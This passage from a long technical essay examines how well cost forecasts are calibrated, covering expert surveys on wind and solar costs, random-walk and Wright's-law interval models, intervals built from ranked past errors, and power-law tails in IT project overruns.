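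Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes virtually all forecasts from around 2015 as wrong, not only those of the surveyed experts. The survey team speculates that the reasons may include price pressure from competitive auctions, rapid growth in turbine size, industrialised production of the other parts of wind farms, and low interest rates and materials prices. The team had worried beforehand that people who work in wind power would be too optimistic about it, but over these five years they were too pessimistic.

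A standard way to measure the acceleration is the learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its cumulative capacity doubles. One doubling reduces a cost of 100 to 85 at a learning rate of 15%, and to 60 at a rate of 40%. For onshore wind, the long-run rate is 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 it was 35% to 46%.

The 2020 experts treated the five fast years as a one-time gain and did not expect the fast rate to continue. Their best guesses for onshore wind start from the new, lower cost and imply a learning rate of about 13%, in line with the long-run trend. Todd faced the same question about AI in 2025 and chose a midpoint between the fast trend and the slow one.

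In 2020, experts left somewhat more room for lower costs than in 2015. Their low-cost case for 16 years ahead was roughly a quarter below their best guess, up from roughly a fifth in 2015. But that extra room is small next to the earlier miss. If the 2015 experts expected costs to fall at an even pace to 2030, they expected a fall of about 8% by 2019. Costs actually fell 45%, which put them about 40% below the best guess after only five years.

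Wiser and colleagues also report virtually no overlap between the 2015 and 2020 ranges of experts' best guesses, measured from the 25th to the 75th percentile of respondents, which shows how much opinion moved. Such a range measures how much experts disagree with one another, so it is not a forecast interval. If they all rely on the same recent history, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

The wind miss is closer to one observation about calibration than to 163. Even with a calibrated group, costs should fall below the low-cost case one time in ten. The results for wind power on land and at sea are also not independent, since the same auctions, interest rates and materials prices affected both. Wiser and colleagues say the result adds to other evidence of overconfidence, but they call the lessons for elicitation tentative.

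Some of the causes on their list have since reversed. Interest rates and materials prices rose steeply in the early 2020s, and in 2023 developers cancelled several offshore wind projects in the United States and Britain because costs had risen. In the earlier example, if the cost of finance goes from 7% to 9% and nothing else changes, the wind farm's levelized cost rises from $46 to $54, or 17%. That would cancel about half of the fall that the median expert expected by 2035. Solar module prices, by contrast, dropped to new lows in the early 2020s.

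Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, compiled more than 33,000 figures from 114 studies, most of them published since 2020. They cite recent research that finds many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Most of these projections cannot be checked for coverage because they come without probabilities. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, for example, publishes conservative, moderate and advanced scenarios each year but does not say how likely costs are to land between the conservative and advanced ones. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues suggest that modellers use the minimum and maximum in their data to assess the range of possible outcomes. That range is probably too narrow, because studies that share a wrong assumption will all be wrong together, and because the researchers had already removed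 outliers that regional or technical differences could not explain.

### What makes experts give wider ranges

If expert ranges are too narrow, the design of an elicitation might help. Nemet and colleagues converted all the answers in their 16 studies to levelized costs and measured each expert's uncertainty as

(90th percentile − 10th percentile) / median

An expert whose low, median and high estimates are 4, 6 and 10 cents has an uncertainty range of (10 − 4)/6 = 1. Dividing by the median makes expensive and cheap technologies comparable. Nemet and colleagues then used regressions to separate the effects of the survey's format, the expert's background and the level of research spending.

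Nemet and colleagues' main finding is that experts who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by mail. The difference is 33% in the manuscript version. The online surveys already included training and interactive graphs to reduce overconfidence, so the effect of the interview came on top of those measures. Nemet and colleagues think a good interviewer can push an expert past a quick answer, but they acknowledge that experts who agree to a long interview may already take a broader view.

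Interviewed experts' intervals were wider almost entirely because their 10th percentiles were lower, meaning their best cases were more optimistic. Their 90th percentiles hardly differed. The extra width helped for wind power, where costs turned out to be at the low end, but it would not have helped for a technology whose costs rose unexpectedly, as they have for nuclear plants.

Experts' backgrounds made a smaller difference. Academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider ranges than people in industry, and Americans gave wider ranges than Europeans. In the manuscript, academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of industry experts, mainly because of the answers on nuclear power. The choice of experts can also affect the central estimate. In the 2020 wind survey, the median project developer expected floating wind farms in 2035 to cost 6% more than fixed-bottom ones had in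 2019, while the median turbine manufacturer expected them to cost 23% less. There were only ten developers and eight manufacturers, so inviting a few more from either group could have shifted the combined forecast.

Nemet and colleagues found that higher research spending made experts more uncertain about costs in 2030. This may be the most surprising finding, since one might expect more research to settle what a technology will cost. It is less secure than the finding on interviews, because the manuscript reported no significant overall effect, with wider ranges for solar power and narrower ones for biofuels. Part of the increase may also be arithmetic, because the uncertainty measure divides an expert's range by the middle figure. If more research lowers an expert's figures from 4, 6 and 10 cents to 3, 5 and 9, the range is still six cents wide, but the measure rises from 1 to 1.2.

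Briefings on the policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology can also widen ranges. In a pilot study, forecasters who learned about these factors gave wider intervals than forecasters who had no help. The researchers propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who know about policy and technology adoption. The approach is promising for energy because an engineer might leave out factors such as climate policy and auctions, which are suspected causes of the 2019 misses.

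But widening a range improves it only if the original was too narrow. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and experts give 80% intervals that are half as wide as they should be. These would contain the outcome 48% of the time. Widening them by a third raises coverage to 61% and improves the average interval score by about 12%. If the intervals were already the right width, the same widening would make the score about 8% worse. Meng and colleagues' results suggest that energy experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so interviews and briefings probably help. The pilot's finding about width does not show this by itself, because showing it requires forecasts whose outcomes are known.

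### One common shift or a standing bias

Meng and colleagues favour a sector-wide change as the explanation for the one-sided misses, though the misses could also mean that experts habitually underestimate progress in energy technology. Climate policies spread, markets grew and investors' attitudes shifted, and costs fell faster than either expert opinion or past trends had suggested. Anadon, the senior author, adds that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. On this view, the misses for all six technologies reflect the same unexpected change.

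A change in the cost of finance is one example of such a shift. Finance costs are part of the levelized cost of every plant that is expensive to build and cheap to run, including wind, solar and nuclear plants. A long period of low interest rates therefore makes all of them cheaper at once, and experts on different technologies could all miss the drop because they did not expect low rates.

A common shift, such as a change in policy or interest rates, can explain why the medians of both experts and models were too high. It explains much less of the difference in coverage. The models had no information about the coming policies, but their ranges were wide enough to contain the outcome much more often. The experts could have allowed for such a shift by giving wider ranges. Even if the direction of their errors was bad luck, the narrowness of their ranges looks like a separate fault.

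Forecasts from other periods and technologies do not support the idea of a standing bias. *How predictable is technological progress? (2015)* cites evidence that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Those forecasters overestimated progress for much longer than the wind experts underestimated it.

Forecasts of geothermal power costs may miss in the same way. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) compiles data on all 514 plants built over about seventy years, 206 of them with known costs, and estimates that costs have risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% confidence interval roughly 3% to 41%). The International Energy Agency's 2024 report on geothermal power, which relied on expert elicitation, projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Solar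 power has one of the fastest learning rates on record, with costs falling about 34% per doubling by one estimate. Even at that rate, an 80% fall would take almost four doublings, or about fifteen times the present capacity. The projection depends on new drilling methods that could allow geothermal plants outside the few places with suitable rock and water, so the record of older plants is not conclusive evidence against it. After assessing the new methods, Mueller and colleagues think that rapid global cost declines are unlikely.

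The 51 interviews with geothermal specialists suggest how geothermal differs from solar power. Developers use the best sites first, each new site has different rock, drilling rules vary from place to place, and much of the necessary skill stays with local drilling crews. Solar modules, by contrast, are much the same everywhere, so an improvement in one factory can reach every buyer.

In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the models projected lower costs than the experts did for technologies that consist of many small, identical units, and higher costs for technologies built as large, complex projects. If the models turn out to be more accurate, the experts will have expected too little progress in the first group and too much in the second. Adding the same allowance for faster progress to every expert forecast would then make the forecasts for the second group worse.

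*The structure of technological learning* shows that projections of electrolyser costs can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on whether the model assumes that experience in one region or with one design lowers costs in others. A model's cost range will also be too narrow if it does not account for this choice.

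## Intervals built from the errors of past forecasts

The statistical models that beat the energy experts on coverage base the width of their ranges on the errors of past forecasts. If past forecasts of the same kind were often wrong by a factor of two, the next range should allow for an error that large. An analyst can do this by assuming a model of how costs move and working out how large its errors should be, or by collecting old forecasts and ranking their errors. Either way, the range is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones.

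### Log cost as a random walk

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, which is a generalised form of Moore's law. On a logarithmic scale, such a fall is a straight line. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, add noise to the line by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

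The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.10 means cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The shocks are normally distributed around zero, and their standard deviation K is the technology's volatility.

Earlier studies usually fitted a line to the data and treated departures from it as temporary, so an expensive year had no effect on later ones. In a random walk every shock is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. The shocks therefore accumulate, and over ten years their total has ten times the variance of a single shock and about 3.2 times the standard deviation.

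The forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. That estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes, and it depends only on the first and last costs in the record, since everything in between cancels out. The forecast error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the τ future shocks

The future shocks contribute a variance of τK². An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, so the drift contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

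variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error variance from estimating the drift grows with the square of the forecast horizon, and it exceeds the variance from yearly shocks once the horizon is longer than the record. For a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the shocks contribute 20 times the variance of a single year's shock, and the uncertain drift contributes 80 times.

The volatility K is also an estimate, and if a short record happens to contain only quiet years, K will be too small and the interval too narrow. Dividing a normal error by an estimated standard deviation gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the centre for a normal distribution, but 1.73 for the t distribution when m is 20 and 2.13 when m is 5. The average squared error, measured in units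 of the estimated volatility, also rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

### A ten-year forecast worked through

Suppose a technology has had 20 yearly cost changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and an analyst wants a 90% interval for ten years ahead. The median log change is 10 × −0.10 = −1, so the median forecast is 37% of today's cost. The variance factor is 10 + 100/20 = 15, so the standard error is 0.15 × √15 = 0.58. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.00, so the interval runs from −2.00 to 0.00 in logs, or from about 13% to 100% of today's cost.

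| What the analyst treats as known | 90% interval, share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| Drift and volatility | 17% to 80% |
| Volatility only | 14% to 96% |
| Neither | 13% to 100% |

Most of the extra width comes from the drift. If the random walk is the right model, the nominal 90% interval of 17% to 80% will contain the outcome only about 80% of the time. With five past changes instead of 20, the same shortcut would reduce coverage to about 60%. People in the commuting-time experiment took much the same shortcut.

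The interval is symmetric in logs, since each end differs from the median by a factor of 2.7, but it is asymmetric in dollars. If the technology costs $100 today, the median is $37, the low end is $23 below that and the high end is $64 above it. An interval around the same median that was symmetric in dollars would have to start below zero to reach $100.

The lopsidedness also makes the average outcome higher than the median. If the errors were normal in logs, the average cost after ten years would be about 44% of today's, compared with a median of 37%. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, which needs no estimate of volatility. Someone budgeting for many purchases would care more about the average, because a budget based on the median would set aside too little money.

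### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They then made every hindcast the data allowed, fitting the model to only five yearly changes each time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

Because the formula scales each error by the technology's volatility and the forecast horizon, errors from technologies as different as transistors and beer should follow the same t distribution, so Farmer and Lafond could pool them. But the forecasts overlap heavily, so they are not independent. To account for this, the researchers simulated thousands of data sets with the same number and length of records, repeated the hindcasting on each, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

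The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but they were too large at every horizon, with squared errors about twice the predicted size. If the whole distribution is wider to match, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain roughly 80%.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. Their corrected model adds part of last year's shock to this year's:

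change in log cost = drift + shock + θ × last year's shock

With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon, and the pooled distribution was consistent with the predicted one. This θ implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Allowing for this correlation nearly doubles the variance over long horizons, because runs of good or bad years take longer to cancel out. In the worked example, it widens the interval from 13%–100% to about 10%–141%.

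Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the weighted average was only 0.25, and tests rejected a model with that value. So 0.63 may reflect more than autocorrelation. A slowly changing drift, for example, would also make errors larger than the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong. The correction works for setting interval widths on these data whatever the cause, but because it was fitted to them, it could be too small elsewhere.

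The errors were also slightly asymmetric. At longer horizons, costs tended to exceed the forecast, so the model overestimated progress. Up to 11 years ahead, this tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. The energy experts had instead underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of tails fatter than the t distribution's, whereas errors in some IT budgets follow a power law.

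The table applies the corrected formula to five of the technologies, using all the yearly changes in each record.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Years of data | Median after 10 years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 79 | 82% | 70% to 95% |
| Ethanolamine (a chemical) | −0.06 | 0.04 | 18 | 55% | 38% to 80% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 34 | 37% | 11% to 126% |
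| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 38 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 5% |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 13 | 0.02% | almost nothing to 110% |

Volatility rises with the speed of improvement across the whole data set. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that fast progress may amplify fluctuations or that investors accept more risk for higher returns. So the technologies people most want to forecast have the widest intervals. The record for DNA sequencing is so short and erratic that the interval excludes almost no outcomes.

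The 6,391 forecasts are less varied than their number suggests. US milk supplies about a fifth of them under the paper's counting rule, because longer records allow many more start dates. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally does not change the results qualitatively. But about three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and the chemical records end abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972.

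### Old solar forecasts against the record

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond applied their method to 33 years of past price changes and forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at least as high as the 2013 price. Their formula gives a median 2030 price of about $0.15 and a 90% interval from $0.03 to $0.82, an almost 30-fold range, in 2013 dollars.

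For 2019, the same formula gives a median of $0.45 and a 90% interval of $0.19 to $1.07. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* puts the 2019 price at $0.38 in 2019 dollars, or about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. That is near the 30th percentile of the forecast, so the price fell a little faster than the median forecast. The comparison is approximate because, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), the series uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onward. One price falling inside such a wide interval is also weak evidence for the formula, since even a poor forecaster would probably have been right with an interval that wide.

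In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas for cost reduction on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which assumes a constant learning rate, forecast best. Moore's law, which uses only time, was almost as good, because production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two laws' forecasts nearly the same. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula with more variables fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

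Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They point out that these ranges show a typical error and are not confidence limits. If log errors follow a bell curve, such a range contains between 50% and 60% of outcomes. A 90% interval for 2020 would have run from a little over 1 cent to 25 cents or more.

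The 2020 outcome probably fell inside the narrower range. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA 2025) gives an average of 4.3 cents for new utility-scale solar plants in 2024. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from large plants at about two-thirds of the cost from home systems, which would make home solar about 6.5 cents, or 4.5 cents in 2010 money. Costs were higher in 2020, but if they fell by no more than 15% a year from then to 2024, the 2020 figure was below 9 cents. The two-thirds ratio is old, and home systems may since have become relatively more expensive, so the 2020 figure could be nearer the top of the range.

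Nagy and colleagues treated shocks as temporary in this forecast. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, but they started from the long-run trend line, well below the last observed cost. A random walk would have started from the observed cost and predicted a higher cost for 2020 than they did. Costs then fell unusually fast in the 2010s, as one would expect if they were returning to the trend line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons, but solar in 2009 looks like a case that favoured the older trend-line approach.

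*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) adds autocorrelated shocks to Wright's law, so the change in log cost depends on the growth of cumulative production plus a shock. Earlier work had tested the method with about 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies, and the errors closely matched their predicted size up to 20 years ahead. Way and colleagues then made hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers from a series of past dates. Most later costs of the first three fell within the 95% intervals. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, and their intervals were much wider because the record was short and volatile.

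Containing most of the outcomes is a loose standard for a 95% interval. Way and colleagues also gave these hindcasts the production figures for the years after each start date, which no real forecaster would have. A forecaster in 2010 would not have known how many solar panels the world would build by 2020, and a realistic interval would have to include that uncertainty too.

Even so, the contrast with the energy-economy models behind much climate policy is large. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, that is the difference between costs falling to 77% of their original level and falling to 20%. Many of the models set a floor below which costs cannot fall, and actual costs have repeatedly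 gone below these floors. A floor cuts off the low end of the range regardless of the data, so the errors it causes are all overestimates of cost.

Assuming a fast move away from fossil fuels, Way and colleagues give solar electricity in 2050 a 95% interval of roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, and oil an interval of $20 to $110 a barrel. Solar's range is wider as a ratio, a factor of 20 against 5.5, but oil's is wider in dollars.

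### Ranges from ranked errors

An analyst can build an interval from a record of past forecasts without assuming any distribution for the errors. Suppose the analyst has 19 past forecasts and divides each outcome by its forecast. If the next case is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so it has a 90% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the 19 past ratios.

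The method produces lopsided intervals when the errors are lopsided. Suppose the 19 ratios come from cost forecasts that were mostly too high, and the smallest is 0.45, the tenth is 0.80 and the largest is 1.10. For a new forecast of $50 per megawatt-hour, the median is $40 and the 90% interval is $22.50 to $55, which extends $27.50 below the forecast and only $5 above it. The method therefore corrects the centre as well as the width.

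In general, the next ratio falls between the smallest and largest of n past ratios with a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1). An 83% interval needs 11 cases, a 95% interval needs 39, and a 99% interval needs 199. The 90% for 19 cases is an average over all the records an analyst might have had, and about one such record in 20 gives a range whose true coverage is below 77%. The method also gives no estimate of how far a miss might exceed the largest past error, so an analyst cannot use it to detect a thin tail.

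*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tests methods of this kind on the yearly outlooks of the US Energy Information Administration, which cover quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. The agency publishes a reference forecast with higher and lower scenarios, but no probabilities. Across the 2003 to 2014 outlooks, the scenario ranges contained only 14% of the actual values. The paper builds ranges from earlier forecast errors and compares them using a score that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. The best of these ranges scored better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities.

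The lopsided version, however, which used the raw past errors with any tendency to be too high or too low left in, was best for only two of the 18 quantities. Centring the errors on the official forecast worked better, and a plain normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors was best for nine. The direction of past errors seldom predicted the direction of later ones, so correcting for it usually made the forecast worse. The test covers a single decade in which several energy trends changed, and a forecast of no change would have beaten the agency's own for ten of the 18 quantities.

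Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, build 80% intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation. They take the 11 most recent forecast errors, ignore their signs, and extend the interval above and below the new forecast by the ninth smallest. On data from 2013 to 2023, these intervals contained the actual outcome close to 80% of the time. Keeping the signs lowered coverage by up to about ten percentage points in the earlier data, and sometimes produced an interval that did not contain the forecast itself.

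The small number of past errors probably explains much of that gap. By the ranking argument, a range based on the ninth-smallest of 11 unsigned errors should contain the next outcome 9 times in 12, or 75%. With signed errors, the usual quantile formula sets the ends of the range at the second-lowest and second-highest errors, and that range should contain the next outcome 8 times in 12, or 67%. So the lower coverage does not show that the errors were symmetric. A forecaster with 11 cases who uses signed errors loses some coverage but learns which side the errors fall on.

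An asymmetric interval is worth its drawbacks when the cause of the asymmetry is likely to recur. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* examines forecasts of weekly deaths in Germany, whose errors are skewed upwards because flu epidemics and heatwaves add deaths in irregular bursts and nothing comparable reduces them. Intervals based on past errors captured the skew and its seasonal pattern. The errors in the energy forecasts had no such stable cause. When a technology's costs have repeatedly come in below forecast, the analyst has to judge whether the reason, such as a floor cost in the model, is still there.

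### When the trend breaks

All these intervals depend on the next case resembling the past ones. Suppose a cost has been falling with a drift of −0.10 a year, and an analyst who extends the trend five years ahead has 19 past ratios of actual to forecast cost, ranging from 0.80 to 1.25. If today's cost is $100, the forecast is $61 and the 90% interval is $49 to $76. The cost in five years will be $100 if the fall then stops and $37 if it doubles in speed, both far outside the interval. The analyst will also keep producing bad intervals for years, because the first error from after the break enters the record only when a five-year forecast comes due.

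The random walk is no safer, and the problem is worse when past costs changed more smoothly. For ethanolamine, the simple formula gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cost will be no lower in ten years than it is today. The autocorrelation correction raises that chance to about 1 in 160. Both estimates use only 18 years of data with small fluctuations. The records end just before the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the price of raw materials for many chemicals.

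Several of Farmer and Lafond's records contain clear breaks in trend. They argue that pooling 53 technologies includes the effects of such breaks in the measured errors, so an interval for solar modules also reflects breaks in other technologies. This is a real advantage over relying on a single record. But they selected the 53 by looking at each complete record, and a technology could fail their test because its early progress reversed. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, is among the 13 they left out. The errors from the remaining technologies probably make trends look steadier than a forecaster at the time would have found them. Pooling also does little when one change affects all the technologies at once.

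Using only recent errors helps the analyst adapt, and Becker and colleagues kept their window to 11 years partly for this reason. But a short window leaves too few cases for a 90% interval and may contain no break.

It can also take years to tell whether a trend has broken. In *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, Dardour and Zamora (2026) report for IRENA that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, after more than a decade of steep declines. Given the drift and volatility of solar modules, a year with no fall should happen about one time in four even if the trend is intact. The chance of no net fall drops to about 5% only over a six-year period, or a longer one if good and bad years come in runs.

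## IT project overruns and fat-tailed outcomes

Errors in technology cost forecasts have fairly thin tails, so past errors are a usable guide to how bad the next one could be. IT budgets are less predictable because, although the typical project finishes close to its budget, a minority cost several times as much and account for nearly all of the average overrun. A calibrated 90% interval for an IT project's cost can therefore exclude the outcomes that account for most of the expected overrun.

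### Costs that run to many times the budget

For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues assembled records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, which cost $56.5 billion in all. About half the records came from 104 US government agencies through freedom-of-information requests. The rest came from 29 firms, including contractors that work for many clients. The researchers had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. They divided the actual cost by the estimate, so a project that cost three times its estimate has a ratio of 3.

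The median ratio of actual to budgeted cost was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. The mean was 1.8. The largest ratio was 280, for a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and those projects overrun by 447% on average, costing about five and a half times their budgets. They add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun across all projects (18% × 447%), which matches the whole average overrun in the 2022 data. If both sets of figures describe much the same projects, the other 82% must have cost close to their budgets on average.

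A power law usually fits only the upper part of a data set, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to estimate both the cut-off where the power law begins and the exponent above it. For each possible cut-off, they calculated the exponent that made the data most likely. This tail exponent is one divided by the average of ln(ratio / cut-off) over the projects above the cut-off. They then chose a cut-off ratio of 2.0 because the fitted curve lay closest to the actual distribution there.

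The tail exponent above that cut-off is 1.3. The paper reports 2.3 because it gives the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher. On this curve, a project that has already cost twice its budget has a 41% chance of reaching four times and a 5% chance of reaching 20 times. When the researchers refitted the curve to 5,000 resampled versions of the data, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.20.

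The paper reports that 26.5% of projects lie above the cut-off, but also that 495 projects do, which is 11% of 4,677. The 11% figure is more plausible. If 18% of projects cost more than 1.5 times their budgets, the share that cost more than twice their budgets cannot be 26.5%, and on the fitted curve it would be about 12%.

### Where the expected cost lies

The consequences for a forecast are easiest to see in a power law that starts at 1 and has a tail exponent of 1.2, slightly fatter than the IT estimate. The chance of exceeding x is

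P(X > x) = x^−1.2

For a power law that starts at 1 and has a tail exponent α of 1.2, the 95th percentile is 0.05^(−1/1.2), or about 12, and the 99th percentile is about 46. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 1.2/0.2 = 6. Only 6^−1.2 of outcomes, or 12%, are above 6, so the mean is at the 88th percentile.

By the same ratio, outcomes above any threshold average six times that threshold. Outcomes above the 95th percentile, which is about 12, therefore average about 73. They occur 5% of the time, so they contribute 0.05 × 73, or about 3.6, to the mean of 6, which is 61% of the expected value. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval runs from about 1.04 to 12 and does not show how large the outcomes above it are, though they supply most of the expected cost. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, outcomes above the 95th percentile supply only 6% of the expected value.

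| Tail exponent | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean | Share of the mean from above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 22 | 3 | 37% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 35 | 4.3 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 12 | 46 | 6 | 61% |
| 1.1 | 15 | 66 | 11 | 76% |

The mean is much more sensitive to the exponent than the percentiles are. When the exponent falls from 1.2 to 1.1, the 95th percentile rises by a quarter and the mean nearly doubles. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, although every percentile is still finite.

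Many real IT projects finish on budget, so the effect shows mostly in the overrun. If 11% of projects cost more than twice their budgets and the tail exponent is 1.3, the 95th percentile is about 3.6 times the budget. The 5% of projects above it cost about 15 times their budgets on average and account for about nine-tenths of the average overrun.

### Why the average of past cases is unstable

With a tail exponent of 1.2, the average cost of past projects converges very slowly on the expected cost. The true mean is 6, but the average of 100 outcomes is typically about 4, because most samples of that size contain no extreme case. About five in six samples have an average below the true mean. The rest contain one or more giant outcomes and can overshoot by a wide margin. In one sample in ten, the largest outcome exceeds 300 and adds more than 3 to the average by itself.

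Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many observations under a normal distribution and 64 times as many under this power law. Even with 10,000 observations, the typical average is only about 5.1. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, describe a more extreme case with an exponent of about 1.13, where an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

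The instability also means that a forecaster who averages past costs will usually set the budget too low, even without optimism or other bias. Dropping outliers makes the underestimate much worse. In the same power law, the top 10% of outcomes account for 68% of the expected value, so an analyst who discards them as errors cuts the mean from 6 to about 2.

Percentiles are easier to estimate than averages. With 1,000 observations, an analyst's estimate of the 95th percentile, which is 12 here, would typically be within about 1.4 of the true value. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo suggest treating any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, repeats the rule in a section by Cirillo. The rule is sensible for averages but too broad for percentiles.

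They recommend estimating the tail exponent, which settles down much faster than the average. This helps, but small errors in the exponent still change the expected cost a lot. In the IT data, the resampled exponents average 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Projects above the cut-off would cost about 5.6 times their budgets on average if the exponent were 1.55, and about 15 times if it were 1.15.

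### Does the power law hold up?

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. It also has a long upper tail, but the tail eventually thins out faster than that of any power law. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, but a lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile as the power law in the worked example has a mean of 3.5 instead of 6 and a 99.9th percentile of 66 instead of 316.

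Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested a power law and a lognormal distribution on the IT data. Two goodness-of-fit tests found no significant departure from the power law (p = 0.18 and 0.27). The best lognormal fit covered only ratios of 10 and above, about 100 projects, and the same tests rejected it (p = 0.02 and 0.03). In a direct comparison on all projects that went over budget, the power law fit clearly better.

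That last result is less decisive than it looks, because a lognormal that starts at a cut-off can approximate a power law arbitrarily closely if its centre is low enough and its spread large enough. The best-fitting lognormal should therefore never fit much worse than the power law, and the large gap probably means that the fitting procedure failed to find it. The evidence that the tail is much fatter than a normal distribution's is strong, but the evidence that it is exactly a power law is weaker.

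Pooling dissimilar projects can also create a fat tail. If some organisations keep costs close to budget and others do not, the combined data has more extreme values than a single bell curve would. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) suggests that such pooling may explain a heavy tail in schedule delays. Dividing each project's delay by its duration raised the exponent from 1.5 to 2.5, which means a much thinner tail. The IT ratios are already scaled similarly, with each cost divided by its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also split their data by size, type, duration and source, and found no significant difference between the tails. Those groups are broad, so each could still mix well-run and badly run organisations.

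The paper's boldest claim is that IT projects have no finite average overrun. This rests on cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8, where the estimated tail exponent is below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) accordingly lists IT overruns among quantities whose mean may be infinite. But whether a finite mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and the estimate is no longer below 1 for cut-offs above 18.8. Probably only a few dozen projects lie that far out, too few to tell whether the mean is finite. Real overruns must have an upper limit, since no organisation can spend an infinite sum on software, but that limit may be so high that the average of past projects is a poor guide to future ones.

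The choice of projects could bias the tail in either direction. Of the 367 firms that the researchers approached, 29 took part, and firms that track their costs and share them probably manage projects better than most. The data also leave out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues infer that the true record is worse, which is plausible, although cancelling a project also stops its costs from growing. Because overruns are measured as ratios, a $1,500 job counts as much as a $593 million system. The record 280-fold overrun cost far less money than a 1% overrun on the larger project would have. However, the tails were similar for small, medium and large projects.

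### Chain reactions and biased budgets

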